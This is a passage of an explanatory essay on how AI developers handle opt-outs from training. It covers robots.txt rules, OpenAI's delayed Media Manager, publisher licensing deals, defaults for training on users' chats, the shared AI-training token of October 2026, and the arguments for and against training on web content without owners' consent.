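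The newspaper in the example has grounds to ask why its 2023 refusal had no effect if its domain appears in the list and the provider's crawlers ran only in 2024 and 2025. If the summary names Common Crawl, the newspaper can look for its articles in the archive, though The Atlantic's report is a reason to search the snapshots themselves instead of relying on the public search tool.

The summary would not show whether the investigation was in the training set, because it lists domains rather than pages and the provider may have filtered out much of what it collected. A small local paper's or an illustrator's website would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains, so its owner would learn nothing from the list. The list also can't reveal copies, because an article collected from a forum counts towards the forum's domain.

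Providers write these summaries themselves. The Commission's AI Office can check that a summary is complete and can demand more information, but according to the Act's preamble it will not assess the training data work by work. The newspaper would have to raise its suspicion with the provider, and then perhaps go to court.

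## How AI developers respond to opt-outs

Outsiders can rarely inspect a training set, but they can observe what a company does after people opt out. Some developers treat an opt-out as an obstacle, staying off the website but getting the same material another way. A developer could instead treat it as evidence of what owners want and change how it handles more than that one website.

### Four questions to ask after a refusal

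1. Does the developer stop collecting the material?
2. Does it remove the copies it already holds?
3. Does it stop buying or taking the same material from others?
4. Does it change its default for everyone else?

A developer that keeps its own crawler off a site but still collects the site's content from other sources is working around the opt-out. For example, OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, can stay off a newspaper's site while OpenAI gets the newspaper's articles through Common Crawl.

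One person's opt-out is no reason to change how a developer treats other people's work. But when 93% of the novelists in a survey say they would probably or definitely opt out, that is evidence that many other novelists would too, and a developer that cared what they wanted would at least ask them. NHS Digital took a similar step in 2021, when it shelved its data collection for everyone, not only for the people who had opted out.

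The answers show how far a developer's response goes, but a "no" does not always mean that the company behaved badly. It may be impossible to remove one article from a finished model, and an owner who opted out in order to be paid has little to complain about once the developer pays.

| Response | Stops collecting | Removes copies it holds | Stops getting it elsewhere | Changes the default for others |
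|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot rule, OpenAI | Yes, in tests | No public promise | No public promise | No |
| Google-Extended rule | No, Googlebot still fetches pages for search | No, it covers future Gemini models | No public promise | No |
| Settings for users' chats | New chats stay out of training | Not from finished models | Does not apply | No |
| Shared training token, 2026 | No, it covers use and not crawling | No public promise | No public promise | No |
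| The Stack, BigCode | Yes | Yes, in the next release | No, copies in other people's projects may stay | No |

### Separate controls for training

In 2023, OpenAI and Google each offered site owners a dedicated way to refuse AI training. Microsoft instead reused two existing tags, NoArchive and NoCache, which site owners already used to limit how search engines store and show their pages. According to Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*, the tags would also control whether a page could be used in Bing Chat and to train Microsoft's models. Owners who wanted their pages included didn't need to do anything.

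All three companies chose an opt-out, each with its own mechanism. Google-Extended requires the most trust from site owners, because Google still fetches their pages for search and excludes those pages from training internally.

### Media Manager

Robots.txt doesn't help illustrators whose pictures appear on other people's sites. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators tell OpenAI which works they owned and whether the company could train on them. The software was meant to recognise those works wherever they appeared, so an opt-out would have applied to the work itself rather than to a website. OpenAI said the tool would be ready by 2025.

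TechCrunch reported on 1 January 2025 that OpenAI had missed its own deadline for an opt-out tool, and people who had worked there said the tool had not been a priority. OpenAI does not appear to have released it since. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, which set out the company's controls in October 2026, described only robots.txt.

The reason may be partly technical. Recognising altered copies of a work across billions of files is hard, as the makers of the DECORAIT prototype found, and OpenAI would have had to decide between people claiming the same picture. But OpenAI knew most of this when it set the date, and it has not publicly explained why the tool never came. Artists who put off using other tools in 2024 because they expected a better one did not benefit from waiting.

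### Licences for publishers that had refused

Developers have paid some of the content owners who opted out. Several publishers that had blocked GPTBot let it back in after their parent companies signed deals with OpenAI. The New York Times blocked GPTBot in August 2023 and sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. In May 2025 the Times licensed its journalism to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Microsoft says its training data includes material from "negotiated arrangements" with publishers. It has also started to pay publishers whose work appears in Copilot's answers, according to thekeyword.co.

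A licence is a good response to an opt-out for the owner who gets one. It satisfies a publisher that wanted to be paid, and it makes the terms clear to both sides. But developers have mostly signed with large publishers and platforms, whose refusals hurt them, and a local paper that adds the same opt-out to its robots.txt file is very unlikely to be offered a licence.

The party that signs a licensing deal may also not be the one who wrote the material. In 2024 Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI and blocked most other crawlers from its site. It made both decisions on its users' behalf, leaving them in the position of Sabrina, the interviewee who saw no way to refuse except to leave her online community.

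The largest removal of material came from a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims over the pirated copies in its library, and to destroy those files. The settlement did not require Anthropic to retrain any model. The lawsuit did more than robots.txt has to get already collected material deleted, but only for books that Anthropic had taken from pirate sites.

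### Settings for users' own data

AI companies also train on what people type into their products, and they choose whether users are included by default. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* announced that the company would train Copilot's models on consumer data from Copilot, Bing and the MSN news service, including how people interact with advertisements. Microsoft says users can easily opt out. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns a setting off. Anthropic left consumer chats out of training by default until 2025, when it asked users to accept new terms on a screen with the training setting already switched on.

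Developers usually train on business customers' data only if the customer agrees, as OpenAI does. Companies have confidential information and lawyers, and would buy from another developer if the default were different. So developers can run an opt-in system when their customers insist on it. Personal users with the same worry about a medical question or a draft contract have to find the setting to opt out.

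Website owners may come under a similar rule through terms they accepted for another reason. According to Sasson's site, Technical SEO News, Meta's commercial terms of 30 October 2026 give Meta the right to crawl the website of any business that uses its products and to train AI on it. This would presumably include a café that keeps a Facebook page to list its opening hours.

### The training token of 30 October 2026

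On the day those terms took effect, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour the same robots.txt instruction against AI training. Kevin Kelley, who works on web standards at Anthropic, had written its specification. That afternoon he told an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) mailing list that Anthropic had begun to build support for it, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

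Kelley's draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (2026), adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. Owners write an ordinary group of rules, but on the line where a crawler's name would normally go, they put the name of a purpose. Kelley calls this name a policy token. His example is:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses AI training on the whole site except the press kit, because the longer matching path wins in robots.txt.

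In *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Sasson (2026) points out two consequences of the token that an owner could easily miss. First, the token expresses a preference about use, so a company can respect it and still download every page. An owner who wants to keep crawlers away still needs rules that name them, or a network block. Second, the asterisk group, which covers crawlers that a file doesn't name, never applies to the token. No file had a group for the token before October 2026, so none of the refusals that publishers had written since 2023 counts as a shared preference. Rules against GPTBot and other named crawlers still work for those crawlers, but anyone who wants the new, broader refusal has to opt out again.

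The IETF has not endorsed Kelley's draft, which is an individual submission. Anyone can make one, and people send in more than 1,000 a year, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). The IETF's AI Preferences working group has spent nearly two years on the subject and has adopted two other drafts, Keller and Thomson's vocabulary for preferences and one on attaching those preferences to robots.txt. Alissa Cooper, who chaired the IETF from 2017 to 2021, thinks the formal status of Kelley's draft may not matter much. If four of the largest AI and search companies read its token and site owners write it, the token will become the usual signal whatever the working group decides.

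### What each company promised

| Company | Commitment | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has begun to implement the draft | No date given |
| OpenAI | Will honour the token and keep its existing crawler controls | "In the coming months" |
| Microsoft | Will honour it for training, with a separate setting for grounding | 1 February 2027 |
| Google | Will treat it as a block on Google-Extended, unless the site has its own rule for Google-Extended | Early 2027 |
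| Meta | None | None |

Google's version reaches further than the token's name suggests. Because Google-Extended also covers grounding, a site that refuses training through the token will drop out of Gemini's answers too, unless it does something about it. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes Google's advice, which is to allow Google-Extended explicitly:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
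Disallow: /

User-Agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

This file refuses training at the other three companies. At Google it permits both grounding and training, because a publisher can't let Gemini cite its articles without also letting Google train on them. Microsoft is separating the two, so Google's coupling of them looks like a choice rather than a technical limit.

Years of blocked crawlers and complaints did not lead Google to offer publishers a separate opt-out from its AI search features, but it began testing one when a regulator required it. In early 2026, a publisher could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by weakening its ordinary search results. Google's controls on search snippets also applied to AI Overviews, according to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, but a publisher that used them to withhold its text also lost the preview under its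 link. Blocking Googlebot could remove the publisher from search altogether. In June, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed a binding requirement, and Google began testing the separate opt-out in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners, as PPC Land reports.

Microsoft's offer is the most detailed. It will let owners set a training preference for a single page, and a separate preference for grounding that defaults to "allow". A middle setting for grounding keeps a page available to Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but not to the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Neither preference affects ordinary Bing rankings.

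Microsoft is replacing the two tags it adopted in 2023 with new preferences. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) gives 1 March 2027 as the deadline for sites to switch, as do Rijo and Sasson. Abu-Fadel gives 1 February, probably confusing the deadline with the day Microsoft starts reading the new preferences. Sites that still use the old tags on 15 December 2026 can set a grounding preference that expires on 30 September 2027.

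After 1 March, Microsoft will treat pages without a new preference as open to grounding, so a website owner who does nothing will lose her refusal. An owner who converts only some of her pages is worse off, because Microsoft will ignore the old tags across the whole site once it finds one new preference there. When NHS Digital replaced the Type 2 opt-out in 2018, it carried patients' refusals over. Microsoft could have done the same by treating an old tag as a refusal until the owner changed it.

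Meta has not committed to honoring the token. According to Abu-Fadel, a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, posted on X that Meta was firmly in favour of letting publishers state how others may use their work.

### The case for one signal, and its critics

The main argument for the token is that it would save publishers work. Three lines would replace the long lists of crawlers they now maintain, and would cover every participating company, including any that launches its crawler later. The token would also stop a company from avoiding an opt-out by renaming its crawler.

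Reusing the existing robots.txt grammar also helps, because crawlers can already look up a group of rules by name. According to Sasson, Google's software ignores any line in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise, which is a problem for signals that need a new kind of line, such as Cloudflare's Content Signals.

Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition on technical standards, objects that the draft permits training unless the owner refuses. The draft doesn't quite grant that permission, since Keller and Thomson's vocabulary treats silence as an unknown preference, and leaving the token out of a file expresses no preference. But companies do train on pages whose owners have said nothing, so his objection holds in practice. A better signal makes opting out easier, but owners still have to opt out. Springer also said that companies backing a draft before the working group had reviewed it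 was "the antithesis" of the standards process.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, called the token "window dressing". He noted that the four companies have not promised to stop buying from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. This is the most serious criticism, because refused articles are most likely to reach a model through archives and other people's copies. A preference about use should cover those copies, since training on an archived page is the same use as training on a fresh one. The companies could apply the preference to copies by checking each site's current robots.txt before they train. None has said it will, and Microsoft's promise covers preferences that it reads "as it crawls". Bannister still thought the token was worth having as "one other arrow to put in your quiver".

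Cooper objects that the token covers too little. The working group has provisionally agreed on a definition of search, so Google and Microsoft, which together run nearly all of web search, could have backed a simple way to accept search and refuse training. An October 2025 draft submitted to the IETF had already proposed categories for search and training. Many site owners seem to want to accept search but refuse training. Rijo reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare's network block AI training and under 1% refuse search.

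The working group is still debating grounding and other uses of a page after training, which may now matter more to publishers than training. In one measurement cited by thekeyword.co, results with an AI Overview drew 47.5% fewer clicks on desktop. Reddy (2026) argues in *AI firms offer a 'do not train' switch* that Indian news sites have more to fear from readers who get their news from AI and video and never click through. Such a publisher may welcome the token but still lose most of what it was trying to protect.

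### What honouring refusals costs a model

Developers would have a strong reason to resist opt-outs if honoring them badly damaged models. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Swiss university EPFL, measured the damage by training pairs of language models that differed only in their data. One model learned from a full web collection, and the other from the same collection without the pages of sites whose robots.txt refused AI crawlers in January 2025. They call the difference in test performance the data compliance gap.

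The gap was close to zero for general knowledge but larger in specialised fields. Models trained without data from the major biomedical publishers did worse on biomedical questions. Fan and colleagues also took models trained only on compliant data and trained them further on the opted-out material, to see what a developer would gain by adding it later. They concluded that this material might help in specialised subjects.

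Thousands of sites repeat the date of a battle or the rules of chess, so a model loses little when some of them opt out. Far fewer carry the details of a drug trial, so a model loses more when those sites do.

The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones can absorb more rare material, so the gap might grow with size. The tests measured knowledge, not other qualities such as prose or grasp of recent news. The result reflects opt-outs as of January 2025, when most websites had not opted out. It is good evidence that developers could honour those opt-outs with little harm to a general model, but it doesn't show what would happen under an opt-in system, where a developer would lose every site that had not agreed.

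Developers can also honour opt-outs made after the data was collected. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre did this for Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, released in September 2025. They applied websites' robots.txt files from January 2025 to pages that crawlers had collected years earlier. A newspaper that began blocking the crawlers on their list in 2023 would therefore have had its 2022 articles removed. No large commercial developer is known to do this, although it mostly requires looking up each domain once.

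### The developers' case for training without asking

Interested parties make most of the arguments on both sides, though this doesn't make the arguments wrong. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, published *AI and Copyrights* (2026), which argues that training is fair use, and also runs the blog Project DISCO. Meta paid for Biga's defence of the EU opt-out. On the other side, the News/Media Alliance represents publishers that want licence fees, SPUR is a publishers' body, and Raptive earns money when people visit websites. Cooper's institute at Georgetown University has no obvious commercial stake, though the foundation that helped to start it also funds journalism.

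The strongest argument against requiring opt-in consent is about transaction costs, the time and money it takes to find an owner and agree on terms. Stable Diffusion learned from about 2.3 billion images. If contacting each owner had cost ten cents an image, the total would have been $230 million, more than twice what Stability AI had raised by early 2023. Most owners would never have answered, and many couldn't have been found. On this view, an opt-in rule would effectively ban training on the open web, even where most owners wouldn't have minded.

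This argument works well for the silent majority of owners, but it is a poor reason to ignore those who refuse, since their answer is already on record and takes almost no effort to read. The argument is also weaker for large collections with few owners. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. A developer could license those works through a modest number of contracts, and collective licences of the kind that ALCS proposes would extend this approach to individual authors. An opt-out also shifts the work of arranging permission to owners, who have to learn about the training, find the form and fill it in for one company after another.

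A second argument is that any single work adds almost nothing to a model, so its owner has lost almost nothing. Fan and colleagues' result supports the premise, but by the same reasoning a voter who threw away her ballot unread has also lost almost nothing. A developer that relies on this argument also can't easily claim that honouring refusals would be ruinous, because leaving out works of so little value would do little harm. The argument is more consistent as a defence of using works unless their owners opt out. Each work is nearly worthless alone, but all of them together are very valuable, and an opt-in system would lose most of them. That may well be true, but it is an argument about how much developers gain from people's silence.

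Developers also say they need no permission because training is lawful. On 30 October, the day OpenAI promised to honour the shared token, it also published excerpts from 20 court filings that call training fair use, as Esfandiari (2026) reports in *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training*. The US Justice Department had taken OpenAI's side in September and called the question a matter of national security, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that models learn from works and don't reproduce them. The publishers reply that training is unlicensed copying and that the products compete with theirs. Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the combined cases in New York, accepted 56 outside briefs in November, as Hendrix reports, and has not yet ruled.

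*Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, accepts that training is fair use but argues that a chatbot that fetches a page to answer a question must follow the page's licence. Wikipedia's licence requires reusers to give credit.

A win for OpenAI would settle what American copyright law allows, but not what owners have agreed to, since fair use is by definition use without permission. Honoring the token would then be voluntary in the United States, and a company could stop when a competitor did. In the EU, a valid refusal binds developers, so the four companies have less freedom to stop.

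The last argument is public benefit. Very large numbers of people use these models, and a law that let only the richest companies afford training data would exclude universities and small firms. Opt-outs already affect them. A site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler blocks academic researchers along with everyone else, and the researchers can't sign a deal to regain access. This harm is real, and NHS England made much the same argument for using the records of everyone in England.

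Unlike a commercial AI developer, the health service is a public body that treats the people whose records it uses, and ministers answer for it in Parliament. A commercial developer shares its benefits through products that it prices and can withdraw. A broad right for non-commercial research, like the one the EU already has, would meet universities' needs without deciding what commercial developers may take. Commercial developers' argument from public benefit would be more convincing if they accepted some public duty in return, such as showing data owners whether their opt-outs had worked.
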